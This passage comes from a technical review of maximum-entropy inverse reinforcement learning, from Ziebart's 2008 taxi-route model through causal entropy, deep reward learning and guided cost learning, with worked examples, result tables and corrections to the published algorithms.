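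The weights enter the derivation as Lagrange multipliers, which measure how fast the maximum entropy falls as the required feature counts rise. The derivation does not assume that the expert has a reward. Interpreting the multipliers as reward weights requires the further assumption that the expert chooses whole paths at random with these probabilities, much as Rust's model has Harold Zurcher choose between keeping and replacing an engine.

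Oh notes that the distribution also minimises the worst-case error. This is true in one sense if the error is the log loss, $-\ln p(\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is the path the driver takes. The maximum-entropy forecast has an average loss of $\ln Z(w) - w \cdot \tilde f$ for every driver with average counts $\tilde f$, however that driver mixes the paths. Any other forecast has a higher average loss if the driver happens to follow the maximum-entropy distribution.

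The maximum-entropy forecast assumes as little as possible beyond the expert's average features, but it can still be wrong. In the earlier example with four roads, the expert divided its time equally between the fast, safe road and the slow, dangerous one. The maximum-entropy distribution with the same averages uses all four roads equally, with both weights at zero. If the expert cares only about roads that are both fast and safe, a driver who follows this distribution earns half as much reward as the expert.

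### Fitting the weights

The weights still need values. An obvious way to find them is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrated paths is $w \cdot \tilde f - \ln Z(w)$. The derivative of $\ln Z$ is the model's own average feature count, so the gradient is

$$\tilde f - \sum_\zeta p(\zeta \mid w)\, f(\zeta)$$

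or the expert's counts minus the model's. If the model drives too few interstate miles, the interstate weight goes up. At the maximum the gradient is zero, which is the matching constraint again, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy lead to the same distribution.

The log-likelihood is concave when actions have deterministic outcomes, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Ziebart and colleagues point out that likelihoods built from single actions, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, may have several local maxima. Because the learner's expected feature counts match the demonstrator's, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal performance still holds. The learner also gets a single stochastic policy instead of a mixture of policies from which one is drawn at random at the start.

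Exact matching can push the weights to infinity. For the driver in the two-road example who always turns right, every increase in $w_R - w_L$ makes the demonstrations more probable, and no finite value makes a right turn certain. The expert's counts are also only estimates in practice, so Ziebart and colleagues use Dudík and Schapire's 2006 result that allowing some slack in the matching is equivalent to adding an L1 penalty on the weights. If the model's expected visits to each road may differ from the driver's 9 or 0 by up to 0.09, the fitted model turns right 99 per cent of the time, with $w_R - w_L$ at about 0.51.

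### The driver who turns right two times in three

For the second driver in the two-road example, the calculation takes one line. There are two paths, with discounted visits of (1, 9, 0) and (1, 0, 9), and the expert takes the right-hand one twice as often. So

$$\frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{left})} = \frac{e^{w_A + 9w_R}}{e^{w_A + 9w_L}} = e^{9(w_R - w_L)} = 2$$

which means $9(w_R - w_L) = \ln 2$ and $w_R - w_L \approx 0.077$. A driver who turned right only 51 per cent of the time would get a difference of about 0.004.

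The observer can now put a number on the driver's preference, but only relative to how randomly the driver chooses. The Bayesian calculation for the same junction used a gap of 1 and a reliability $\beta$ of $(\ln 2)/9$. The maximum-entropy model fixes $\beta$ at 1 and gets a gap of $(\ln 2)/9$. Choices at this junction depend only on the product of the gap and $\beta$, so the data can't distinguish a driver with a strong preference who chooses unreliably from one with a weaker preference who chooses more reliably.

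The other two degrees of freedom remain, because the junction's weight $w_A$ cancels in the ratio, and so does any constant that we add to all three weights. Gradient ascent still returns an answer, which depends on the starting weights. When all the weights are zero, the model turns each way half the time. Its visit counts are (1, 4.5, 4.5) and the expert's are (1, 3, 6), so the gradient is $(0, -1.5, 1.5)$. Every later step points in the same direction, so a search that starts from zero ends at about $(0, -0.0385, 0.0385)$. Starting from $(5, 2, 2)$, it would end at $(5, 1.9615, 2.0385)$.

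### Adding up paths without listing them

The gradient needs the model's average counts, which are sums over all paths. A route with 40 two-way choices already allows about a trillion paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them with a forward–backward algorithm, similar to those for conditional random fields, a family of models for labelling sequences. On a road network with a known destination it works as follows:

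1. Backward pass: give the destination a total $Z = 1$ and every other state 0. Then, for each action $a$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$, compute $Z_{s,a} = e^{r(s,a)} Z_{s'}$, and let $Z_s$ be the sum of these over the actions in $s$. Repeat until the totals settle, keeping the destination's at 1.
2. Local action probabilities: set $P(a \mid s) = Z_{s,a}/Z_s$.
3. Forward pass: put the driver at the starting state and apply these probabilities step by step, recording how likely each state is at each time.
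4. Add up the visits over time and multiply them by each state's features.

After the backward pass, $Z_s$ is the total weight of all paths from $s$ to the destination. The calculation resembles ordinary planning, except that it adds up the weights of all continuations from each state instead of keeping only the best one.

A driver has three routes from home to work, each with a total reward of −2. Route 3 is a single road. Routes 1 and 2 share a road to a fork and then separate, and the shared road and each branch have a reward of −1. The backward pass gives $Z_{\text{work}} = 1$ and $Z_{\text{fork}} = 2e^{-1}$. At home, the road to the fork has weight $e^{-1} \cdot 2e^{-1} = 2e^{-2}$ and the direct road has weight $e^{-2}$. The driver therefore heads for the fork with probability 2/3 and takes each branch there with probability 1/2, so each of the three routes has probability 1/3.

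*Navigate Like a Cabbie* uses a variant of the forward pass that works with weights instead of probabilities. It computes the combined weight of all ways to reach a road, multiplies this by the road's factor and by the combined weight of all ways to finish the trip, and divides by the total weight of all routes for the trip. For the road to the fork, this gives $1 \cdot e^{-1} \cdot 2e^{-1} / 3e^{-2}$, which is 2/3 again.

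The sums can diverge when paths may be arbitrarily long, even if every road has a cost. Suppose each junction offers two roads to further junctions and each road costs 0.5. Each extra road doubles the number of paths but multiplies the weight of each by about 0.61, so the total grows without limit. In this example, the sums converge only if each road costs more than $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Ziebart and colleagues argue that the sums always converge at the best-fitting weights if the demonstrated trips end after finitely many steps.

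The derivation is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random transitions, the 2008 paper uses an approximation, and *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) describes the resulting link between entropy and likelihood as heuristic.

### Corrections to the published algorithm

The backward pass printed in the main 2008 paper gives every state a starting total of 1, so an implementation that follows it also counts paths that end before reaching the destination. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* starts from the goal alone, and a 2010 revision of the main paper introduced terminal states.

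The printed forward pass has its indices reversed. It calculates visits to a state by adding up earlier visits to the states that can follow it, instead of those that can precede it. At the two-road junction, where the driver starts at A, this formula gives every state a probability of zero by the second step. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* also has an error. According to its text, the cost of a feature rises when the model uses it too much, but the printed update formula would lower it.

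In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) found that both the 2008 algorithm and its 2010 revision compute the visit frequencies only approximately. One reason is that the algorithm uses one set of action probabilities for every step, but when path length is limited, the correct probabilities depend on how many steps remain.

A small example shows the error. A driver with two steps left can wait or go, and stays put after going. Every reward is zero, so the three possible paths (wait twice, wait then go, go at once) should each have probability 1/3. That requires going with probability 1/3 at the first step and 1/2 at the second. The 2008 algorithm uses 1/3 at both steps, which gives waiting twice a probability of 4/9 and waiting then going only 2/9. Snoswell and colleagues give an exact algorithm, which learned better rewards than the approximate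 ones in their experiments.

### Three routes and label bias

Ziebart and colleagues use a figure of three equally good routes to show how their model differs from the action-based one that Ramachandran and Amir used. In the action-based model, the probability of an action depends on the value of the best continuation. Two roads leave home, and the best continuation of each is worth −2, so the driver takes each half the time. One of them leads to a fork where routes 1 and 2 separate, so those routes get 25 per cent each. Route 3 gets 50 per cent, although the driver has no reason to prefer it. On the way back, if the three roads leave work separately, each gets a third.

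This effect is called label bias in work on conditional random fields. The action-based model divides probability only among the alternatives at each junction, so a route through many junctions loses probability at each of them. The best route can become less likely than a worse one. If route 3 is worth −2.1 instead of −2, the action-based model still gives it 48 per cent, against 26 per cent for each of the better routes. The path-based model gives it 31 per cent and the other two 34 per cent each.

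The path-based model has a weakness of its own, because it treats overlapping paths as separate options. Suppose routes 1 and 2 are the same road except at the very end, where the driver can pass a small square on either side. Most people would count two ways to work and expect an indifferent driver to take each half the time. The model still sends two thirds of the traffic along the shared road, though it would send only half that way if the map left out the square. Ng and Russell's sparsity penalty similarly depended on how the observer draws the map. Ziebart and colleagues had data to test which model predicts real drivers better.

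### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and his colleagues recruited 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, with between one month and 40 years of experience, and gave them GPS loggers for 12 weeks. The loggers recorded a position every 6 to 10 seconds, and the drivers covered over 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours. The researchers matched the readings to a road map and split the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. Separating trips is harder with taxis than with most cars, because dropping off a passenger can look like waiting at a red light. They discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. They used a fifth of the rest for training and 7,403 trips for testing.

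The road network was an MDP with more than 300,000 states, one per road segment, and more than 900,000 actions, one per transition between segments. Each trip had its own destination as a terminal state, but all trips and drivers shared one set of weights. The 22 features counted the miles on each type of road, at each speed category and with each number of lanes, as well as five kinds of transition, from hard left to hard right. To save time, the researchers compared each demonstrated path with a fixed set of reasonably good paths rather than with every possible path.

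The table shows how well each model predicted a trip's route from its origin and destination. "Action (costs)" predicts the lowest-cost route under the weights learned by the action-based model. "Time-based" has no learned weights and uses the roads' speeds to predict the fastest route.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
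| Time-based | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action (costs) | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences are significant at the 1 per cent level, though not all are large. The best model beat the fastest route by 6.4 percentage points of shared distance, and the action-based costs account for 5.4 of those points. Most of the gain therefore came from learning drivers' preferences, while replacing action probabilities with path probabilities added about one point.

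The difference in log probability looks more impressive, since it means a typical path is nearly three times as probable. Part of it may be an artefact, because a model that spreads its probability over a restricted set of good paths can give each path a higher probability. The paper is also inconsistent about whether these figures come from the training or test trips.

The learned costs had no natural unit, so the researchers converted them to seconds by assuming a speed of 65 miles per hour on the interstate. They also learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discourages routes with many short roads. Real routes differ in their number of segments, so this cost changes the predictions and can be estimated from the data. It would have no effect at the two-road junction, because every path there has the same discounted number of steps.

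### Predicting turns, routes and destinations

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* applied the same model to a practical use, with more information. The researchers surveyed 21 students about a familiar trip with seven possible routes. In each of six situations, such as rush hour or after snow, no route was the favourite of more than eight students. Google Maps, MapPoint, MapQuest and Yahoo together recommended three different routes for the same trip. In an earlier study of 102 drivers, only 35 per cent of their routes were the fastest according to a commercial planner.

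They therefore added features for the time of day, the day of the week, accidents, congestion and closures. They also gave each road segment its own weight, to cover whatever the other features missed, and used a penalty to keep such specialised weights small. This time they trained on 80 per cent of the trips. They compared the results with those of Markov models, which predict a turn from how often drivers made it before in similar circumstances.

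The test covered 55,725 decisions where the driver had a real choice and the models were given the destination. Random guessing was right 46.4 per cent of the time and the best Markov model 86.2 per cent. The maximum-entropy model reached 91.0 per cent without information about time and traffic and 93.2 per cent with it. Adding the destination did not help the Markov models. Dividing the map into four million possible destination cells reduced their accuracy from 85.8 to 59.3 per cent, because few earlier trips had ended in the same cell. The maximum-entropy model doesn't need such trips, since it applies the same costs to every destination.

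With whole routes the gap was wider:

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Best Markov model | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Maximum entropy | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The fastest-route figures are almost the same as in the main paper, so the two tests were probably about equally hard. The maximum-entropy model gained almost four points of shared distance, but it had both the extra features and four times the share of training data, and the results don't separate their effects. The weights for individual segments can help only on roads the taxis had used.

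To predict an unknown destination, the researchers applied Bayes' theorem. After a driver has gone from $a$ to $b$, the probability of a destination $g$ is proportional to

$$P(g)\; \frac{\sum_{\zeta:\, b \to g} e^{w \cdot f(\zeta)}}{\sum_{\zeta:\, a \to g} e^{w \cdot f(\zeta)}}$$

where $P(g)$ is how common the destination is. The backward pass already supplies both sums. If a single route dominates each sum, and the cheapest route to a western destination has dropped from a cost of 10 to 8 while the one to an eastern destination has risen from 10 to 12, the odds have moved in favour of the west by a factor of $e^4$, about 55.

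They tested this on 1,881 withheld trips. The comparison includes their version of Predestination, a system by Krumm and Horvitz that divides the map into cells and assumes that drivers head efficiently towards their goal. The errors are in kilometres:

| Model | 10% of trip seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, 10×10 grid | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 7.09 | 6.74 |
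| Predestination, 40×40 grid, average | 7.74 | 7.53 | 5.77 | 4.83 | 4.12 | 3.79 |
| Predestination, 80×80 grid, average | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Maximum entropy, most probable point | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| Maximum entropy, average | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

"Average" means that the prediction is the probability-weighted average location. Early in the trip, the maximum-entropy model had a clear advantage only when it used this average. After a tenth of the trip, its single most probable destination was the worst prediction in the table. From 60 per cent of the trip onwards, the model did about as well as Predestination, which needs no learned costs.

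### The reward is still ambiguous

In a 2007 workshop abstract, Ziebart and colleagues wrote that their method removes the ambiguity about reward functions. They also claimed that it performs close to the expert even when the data cannot determine the exact reward. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the first is about behaviour. Maximizing entropy selects one distribution over paths, but many rewards can produce it.

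Snoswell and colleagues describe the method as finding a "most non-committal reward function", which has the same problem. The path distribution is non-committal. The reward need not be, as a change to the two-road example shows. Suppose the second driver may now decide at the start to wait at the junction forever. All of these weights fit the old data exactly:

| Weights on (A, L, R) | Predicted probability of waiting |
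|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.077) | 25% |
| (0, −0.0385, 0.0385) | 32% |
| (0, −0.077, 0) | 40% |
| (0.2, 0, 0.077) | 67% |

Gradient ascent starting from zero returns the second row, and an observer who didn't know about the other rows might mistake the 32 per cent for a finding about the driver.

The taxi weights are ambiguous too. The miles on each type of road add up to the length of the trip, and so do the miles at each speed and the miles with each number of lanes. We can therefore add ten seconds per mile to every road type and subtract ten seconds per mile from every speed category without changing the cost of any route. This is harmless for navigation, even in a new city, as long as every road there has one type and one speed category, but it matters if we read the weights as a description of taxi drivers. The data can't determine how much of the cost of a slow local street is due to its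 speed and how much to its type, so the split depends on the penalty on the weights or the starting point of the search.

In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) distinguish two ways reward functions can differ. Some differences, such as scale, never change the optimal policy, while others change it only in states the expert never visited. The junction's weight is an example of the second kind once waiting is possible. Gleave and Toyer point out that asking people to compare options directly can resolve such cases, though it takes more effort from them. Asking the driver whether waiting is better than turning right would rule out some of the rows in the table.

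## Random outcomes, unknown dynamics and learned costs (2010–2016)

The 2008 maximum-entropy model could treat a taxi driver's choice of turns as a choice of route because each turn leads to a predictable road. For actions with less certain results, the 2008 paper offered only an approximation. The model also relied on hand-made features, known transition probabilities and a full planning calculation at every fitting step. Researchers removed each of these limits between 2010 and 2016, though no single method removed them all.

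### Betting on lucky outcomes

When an action can lead to several states, the 2008 formula multiplies the weight of a path by the probability of its transitions:

$$p(\zeta \mid w) \;\propto\; e^{w \cdot f(\zeta)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth 4 or −4 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0 on average. The three possible paths have these weights:

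- safe: $e^{1} \approx 2.72$
- gamble and win: $\tfrac12 e^{4} \approx 27.30$
- gamble and lose: $\tfrac12 e^{-4} \approx 0.01$

The gamble therefore has probability $27.31/30.03 \approx 0.91$. The formula also implies that 99.97 per cent of gambles succeed, although the coin is fair. Changing the loss from −4 to −400 would still leave the gamble with probability 0.91.

In logarithms, the winning path scores $4 - \ln 2$, or about 3.3, and the safe action scores 1. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes this as an agent that "pays" the logarithm of an outcome's probability to choose it. The deduction is small, at 0.69 for an even chance and about 14 for a one-in-a-million chance.

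Gleave and Toyer, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more drastic case, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). A safe path reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps. A shortcut reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. If the discount factor is below about 0.31, the formula favours the shortcut, even though its average value is −49.5.

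### Counting only the agent's own randomness

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey repaired the method by changing which entropy it maximises. The causal entropy of a policy is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ -\sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Each term measures how unpredictable the action is, given only what the agent knows when it acts. The result of a coin toss can't influence the decision to toss the coin. If we conditioned on the whole sequence of states, there would be no uncertainty about whether the agent gambled, because we could tell from a payoff of 4 or −4 that it had.

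The entropy of a whole path is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the outcomes, so maximising path entropy favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the outcome entropy "bonus entropy". In the example, the bonus for gambling is $\ln 2$, and an agent that received it would gamble with probability 0.42 even if the calculation used the fair coin's true odds.

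The new problem is to find the policy with the greatest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature expectations. As in 2008, the reward weights $w$ enter as the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints. For fixed weights, what remains is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ \sum_t \gamma^t \big( w \cdot \phi(s_t,a_t) - \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \big) \right]$$

which is the ordinary discounted reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

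We can solve this backwards from the last decision. There the value $Q(s,a)$ of an action is just its reward, and the agent picks probabilities that maximise $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,[Q(s,a) - \ln \pi(a \mid s)]$ and add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) - \ln \pi(a \mid s) - 1 + \kappa = 0$$

where $\kappa$ is the multiplier for the total probability. So $\pi(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and substituting this back gives a maximum of $\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The decision before that has the same form, except that $Q$ now includes the discounted average of this maximum over the possible next states. Repeating the argument gives the soft Bellman equations:

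$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials acts as a soft maximum. For values of 1 and 0 it is 1.31, and for values of 100 and 0 it is almost exactly 100. If an ordinary maximum replaces it, the equations describe the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer cite a proof that, for tasks without a fixed end, repeated updates converge to a unique solution whenever $\gamma$ is below 1.

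In the example, $Q$ is 1 for the safe action and $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-4) = 0$ for the gamble. The agent gambles with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$.

The 2008 backward pass differs from this only in using $\ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}$ where the new equations use $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$. Averaging the exponentials before taking the logarithm lets the best outcome dominate. The two expressions agree when only one outcome is possible, so in the two-road example, where the driver turns right two times out of three, the fitted difference $w_R - w_L$ is still about 0.077.

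### Inferring rewards from gambles

The error in the 2008 formula distorts inferred rewards as well as predictions. Suppose an observer knows that the safe action is worth 1 and that the gamble pays $x$ or $-x$, and tries to infer $x$ from an agent that gambles 27 per cent of the time. Under the causal-entropy rule, the agent would gamble this often for any $x$, so the observer learns nothing about $x$. An observer using the 2008 formula would conclude that $x = 0$, whatever its true value, because the formula gives this frequency only when $x = 0$.

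To fit the weights, the observer solves the soft Bellman equations, runs the resulting policy forward with the true transition probabilities, and moves the weights by the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. This can fail on small datasets. Suppose the agent gambles 27 times in 100 and happens to win 16 times and lose 11. With a fair coin, every policy has as many expected wins as losses, so no weights can match the five extra wins. Gradient ascent would raise $x$ forever without changing the predicted behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues suggest avoiding this by computing the expert's expected features with the model's transition probabilities instead of counting the observed outcomes.

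Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the lowest worst-case log loss when a forecaster must predict each action from past events only. Maximising other entropies doesn't give this guarantee.

Their clearest test of the repair was a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a 4×4 grid, each with its own probability of moving successfully and its own liking or dislike for sharing a square with each of the others. Their behaviour could be surprisingly elaborate, as when a fleeing agent helped its pursuer corner a third agent whom the pursuer preferred. In six such settings, the causal-entropy model consistently predicted actions better than a model with the 2008 treatment of random outcomes. The result is more convincing because the agents didn't follow the causal-entropy rule, but picked a planning horizon at random and acted optimally for it.

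In a second simulation, a mechanic tested and replaced parts of a car that would not start. The causal-entropy model predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. It did better because it had the fault probabilities and the cost, profit and time of each repair.

The principle is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to mean-field games, which model very large populations of interacting agents.

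### Rewards that are not weighted sums

The causal entropy method still defined the reward as a weighted sum of features chosen by the designer. A weighted sum of "fast" and "safe" cannot represent the preferences of a driver who values only roads that are both. The designer could add a feature for the combination, but with many features there are too many combinations to list.

Levine and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The unknowns are the rewards $u$ at a limited set of points in feature space, called inducing points. A simple choice is to place them at the features of the states in the demonstrations. The reward of any other state is then

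$$r(s) = k_s^{\top} K^{-1} u$$

where $K$ holds the covariances between the inducing points and $k_s$ those between state $s$ and each inducing point. With a single inducing point of variance 1 and reward 1, a state whose covariance with it is 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, and a very different state gets a reward near 0. The fit maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations plus the log-probability of $u$ under the Gaussian process. It also learns how much each feature matters. Among the many rewards that explain the behaviour, the second term favours smooth ones.

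Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network instead. The change to the algorithm is small. If the reward has parameters $\theta$, the chain rule splits the gradient of the log-likelihood into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big( \mu_E(s) - \mu_{\theta}(s) \big)\, \frac{\partial r_{\theta}(s)}{\partial \theta}$$

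Here $\mu_E(s)$ and $\mu_{\theta}(s)$ are the visits to state $s$ by the expert and by the model. The first factor comes from planning and a forward pass, as before, and the second comes from backpropagation. If the model visits a state more often than the expert does, training lowers that state's reward, along with the rewards of states that the network represents similarly. The linear method is the special case of a single-layer network.

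Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the approaches on artificial grids, where 30 per cent of the expert's actions were random. In the first test, a square's reward depended on its distance to objects of two colours. The linear method failed to capture this relationship. The Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, and the network caught up as the number of demonstrations grew.

In the second test, every square was red or blue. A square had a positive reward if exactly four of the nine squares in its neighbourhood were blue, a negative reward if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. The network learned this rule, but the Gaussian process performed poorly, probably because it assigns similar rewards to similar states, and here neighbourhoods that differ in only one square can have rewards of opposite sign. The second test was new and suited the network, so the two results mainly show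 that each method does well where its assumptions about similar states hold.

A network can also learn its own features. A version with convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring squares, received only the object or colour in each square. It needed more demonstrations, but approached the accuracy of the version with ideal hand-made features. Both versions still required the transition probabilities and a planning calculation for every update.

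Gleave and Toyer point out that with a nonlinear reward, the fit is still maximum likelihood but no longer selects the maximum-entropy policy that matches a list of features, which was the original justification. They add that the method seems to work well in practice.

### Sampling instead of planning

A robot arm's transition probabilities are unknown, and exact planning is infeasible. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimated the model's feature counts from sampled paths.

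Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds a distribution over paths that roughly matches the expert's features and otherwise stays as close as possible to the path distribution of a baseline policy. It measures closeness by relative entropy, the average log ratio of the two probabilities. The solution gives each path a probability proportional to $Q(\zeta)\,e^{w \cdot f(\zeta)}$, where $Q(\zeta)$ is the path's probability under the baseline.

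Importance sampling makes it possible to compute averages under this distribution with samples from a different one. The learner runs any convenient policy and gives each sampled path a weight equal to its target probability divided by its sampling probability. Both contain the unknown transition probabilities, which therefore cancel:

$$\text{weight of } \zeta \;\propto\; \frac{\prod_t \pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\prod_t \pi_{\text{sample}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\; e^{w \cdot f(\zeta)}$$

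Both policies are known, so the learner can compute every term on the right-hand side. It then averages the features of the sampled paths with these weights and compares the result with the expert's average.

On a 50×50 grid with unreliable moves, the method recovered a reward close to the true one from ten demonstrations and only ten sampled paths. A maximum-entropy learner that first estimated the transition probabilities from samples missed the reward at the goal. On a simulated racetrack, where an accurate model was easier to learn, both methods did well.

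Boularias and colleagues then turned to ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. They recorded 17 human attempts and used 10 successful ones as demonstrations. With 1,000 sampled paths, the learned reward led to a simulated policy that always caught the ball. The reward had 290 features, made from 29 measurements in each of 10 time windows. One measurement was whether the ball was in the cup, so the designers had supplied a measure of success, and the algorithm learned how much weight to give it and the other measurements.

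Relative entropy IRL still mishandles random outcomes. If the baseline policy picks the safe action or the gamble with equal probability, the formula again gives the gamble a probability of 0.91. Its other weakness is its fixed sampling policy. If a task requires twenty correct choices, each between two actions, a random policy completes it about once in a million attempts, so the samples will probably contain no good path.

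### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, let the sampling policy improve along with the reward. They work with a cost $c_{\theta}$, the negative of the reward, which a neural network computes. A path has probability $e^{-c_{\theta}(\zeta)}/Z$, and the difficult part is again the partition function $Z$, the sum of $e^{-c_{\theta}(\zeta)}$ over all paths. With $N$ demonstrations $\zeta_i$ and $M$ sampled paths $\zeta_j$, each drawn with probability $q(\zeta_j)$, the learner minimises

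$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{\theta}(\zeta_i) + \ln \left( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c_{\theta}(\zeta_j)}}{q(\zeta_j)} \right)$$

The first term lowers the cost of the demonstrations. The second term, an estimate of $\ln Z$, raises the cost of sampled paths whose current cost is low.

In the two-road example, let the right-hand path cost 0 and the left-hand path $\ln 2$, so that the driver turns right two times out of three and $Z = 1 + \tfrac12 = 1.5$. Suppose the sampler turns right 90 per cent of the time and ten samples contain nine right turns. Each right turn contributes $1/0.9$ and the left turn contributes $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The estimate of $Z$ is the average, $(10 + 5)/10 = 1.5$, which matches the true value. But ten samples from this sampler contain no left turn about 35 per cent of the time. The estimate is then 1.11, and the update has no term that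 raises the cost of turning left.

A sampler that itself turns right two times out of three has no such problem. Every sample then contributes exactly 1.5, so a single one is enough. The best sampler is the policy that the current cost implies, which the learner doesn't have but can approach by reinforcement learning. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and record a few paths.
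2. Add them to all earlier samples and update the cost network.
3. Fit simple linear models of the robot's motion to the latest paths, one for each time step.
4. Use these models to improve the controller under the new cost, with a bonus for entropy and a limit on how much the controller may change, and return to step 1.

Earlier methods solved a full planning problem each time the reward changed. Guided cost learning only needs to partially improve the controller, because importance weights correct for the difference between the controller's trajectory distribution and the one implied by the current cost. Training the controller and cost against each other in this way is equivalent to training a special kind of generative adversarial network.

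With small batches of samples, the learner could lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit, because no sampled path was close enough to them to prevent this. Finn and colleagues therefore added the demonstrations to the samples. When they tested the method on a simulated point mass with a known distribution of paths, the learned paths varied far too much without importance weights and not at all without the entropy bonus.

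### Two preferences about costs

The cost networks had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters in the simulated tasks, and there were at most a few dozen demonstrations. Finn and colleagues acknowledged that such networks add complexity to an already underspecified problem, and they added two penalties in response.

The first asks the cost to change at a steady rate along a path, by adding up the squares of its second differences:

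$$\sum_t \big[ (c_{t+1} - c_t) - (c_t - c_{t-1}) \big]^2$$

Costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 incur no penalty. Costs of 10, 9, 3 and 4 change by −1, −6 and +1, which gives a penalty of $25 + 49 = 74$.

The second penalty, the sum of $\max(0,\, c_t - c_{t-1} - 1)^2$, applies only to demonstrations. Finn and colleagues say it should make the cost fall strictly as the expert approaches the goal, but the printed formula penalises only increases of more than 1. The penalty suits tasks that consist of reaching a target, like placing a dish, but not tasks like stirring a pot or driving laps, where the expert doesn't get steadily closer to a goal.

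On simulated reaching and peg insertion, the first penalty improved the results in all four settings and the second in three. Without the first, the robot arm failed to insert the peg. These penalties serve the same purpose as Ng and Russell's preference for sparse rewards, and demonstrations alone can't show whether they are right. The experiments support them in a different way, by showing that they helped the robot complete the task.

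### Dishes and almonds

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. A cost they had written by hand for this task had produced overly aggressive motions that cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another and had to locate the target cup from camera images. A person gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task by guiding the arm.

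For pouring, the score is the percentage of the 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup. The last column gives the results when the researchers kept the learned cost fixed and trained a new controller for a new target position.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: controller learned with the cost | Guided cost learning: cost reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
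| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | – |

The affine cost uses a linear function plus a constant inside the squared form that all the costs shared. It failed at pouring, which suggests that this task needed the extra flexibility of a neural network. Relative entropy IRL used the same neural network and at least as many samples, so the adaptive sampler probably accounts for most of the difference in the first two rows. In the simulations, giving the older methods more samples generally didn't help, because every sample came from the same distribution.

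Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning builds on the 2008 path formula, and is therefore well founded only when actions have deterministic outcomes. That assumption may be close enough to true for a robot arm with precise motors, but if outcomes are random, the method would bring back the error that causal entropy had removed.

### What a flexible cost leaves open

Ng and Russell's optimality condition, once extended to rewards that depend on the action, already admitted a reward that only restates the expert's policy. The soft Bellman equations admit one too. Set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes it:

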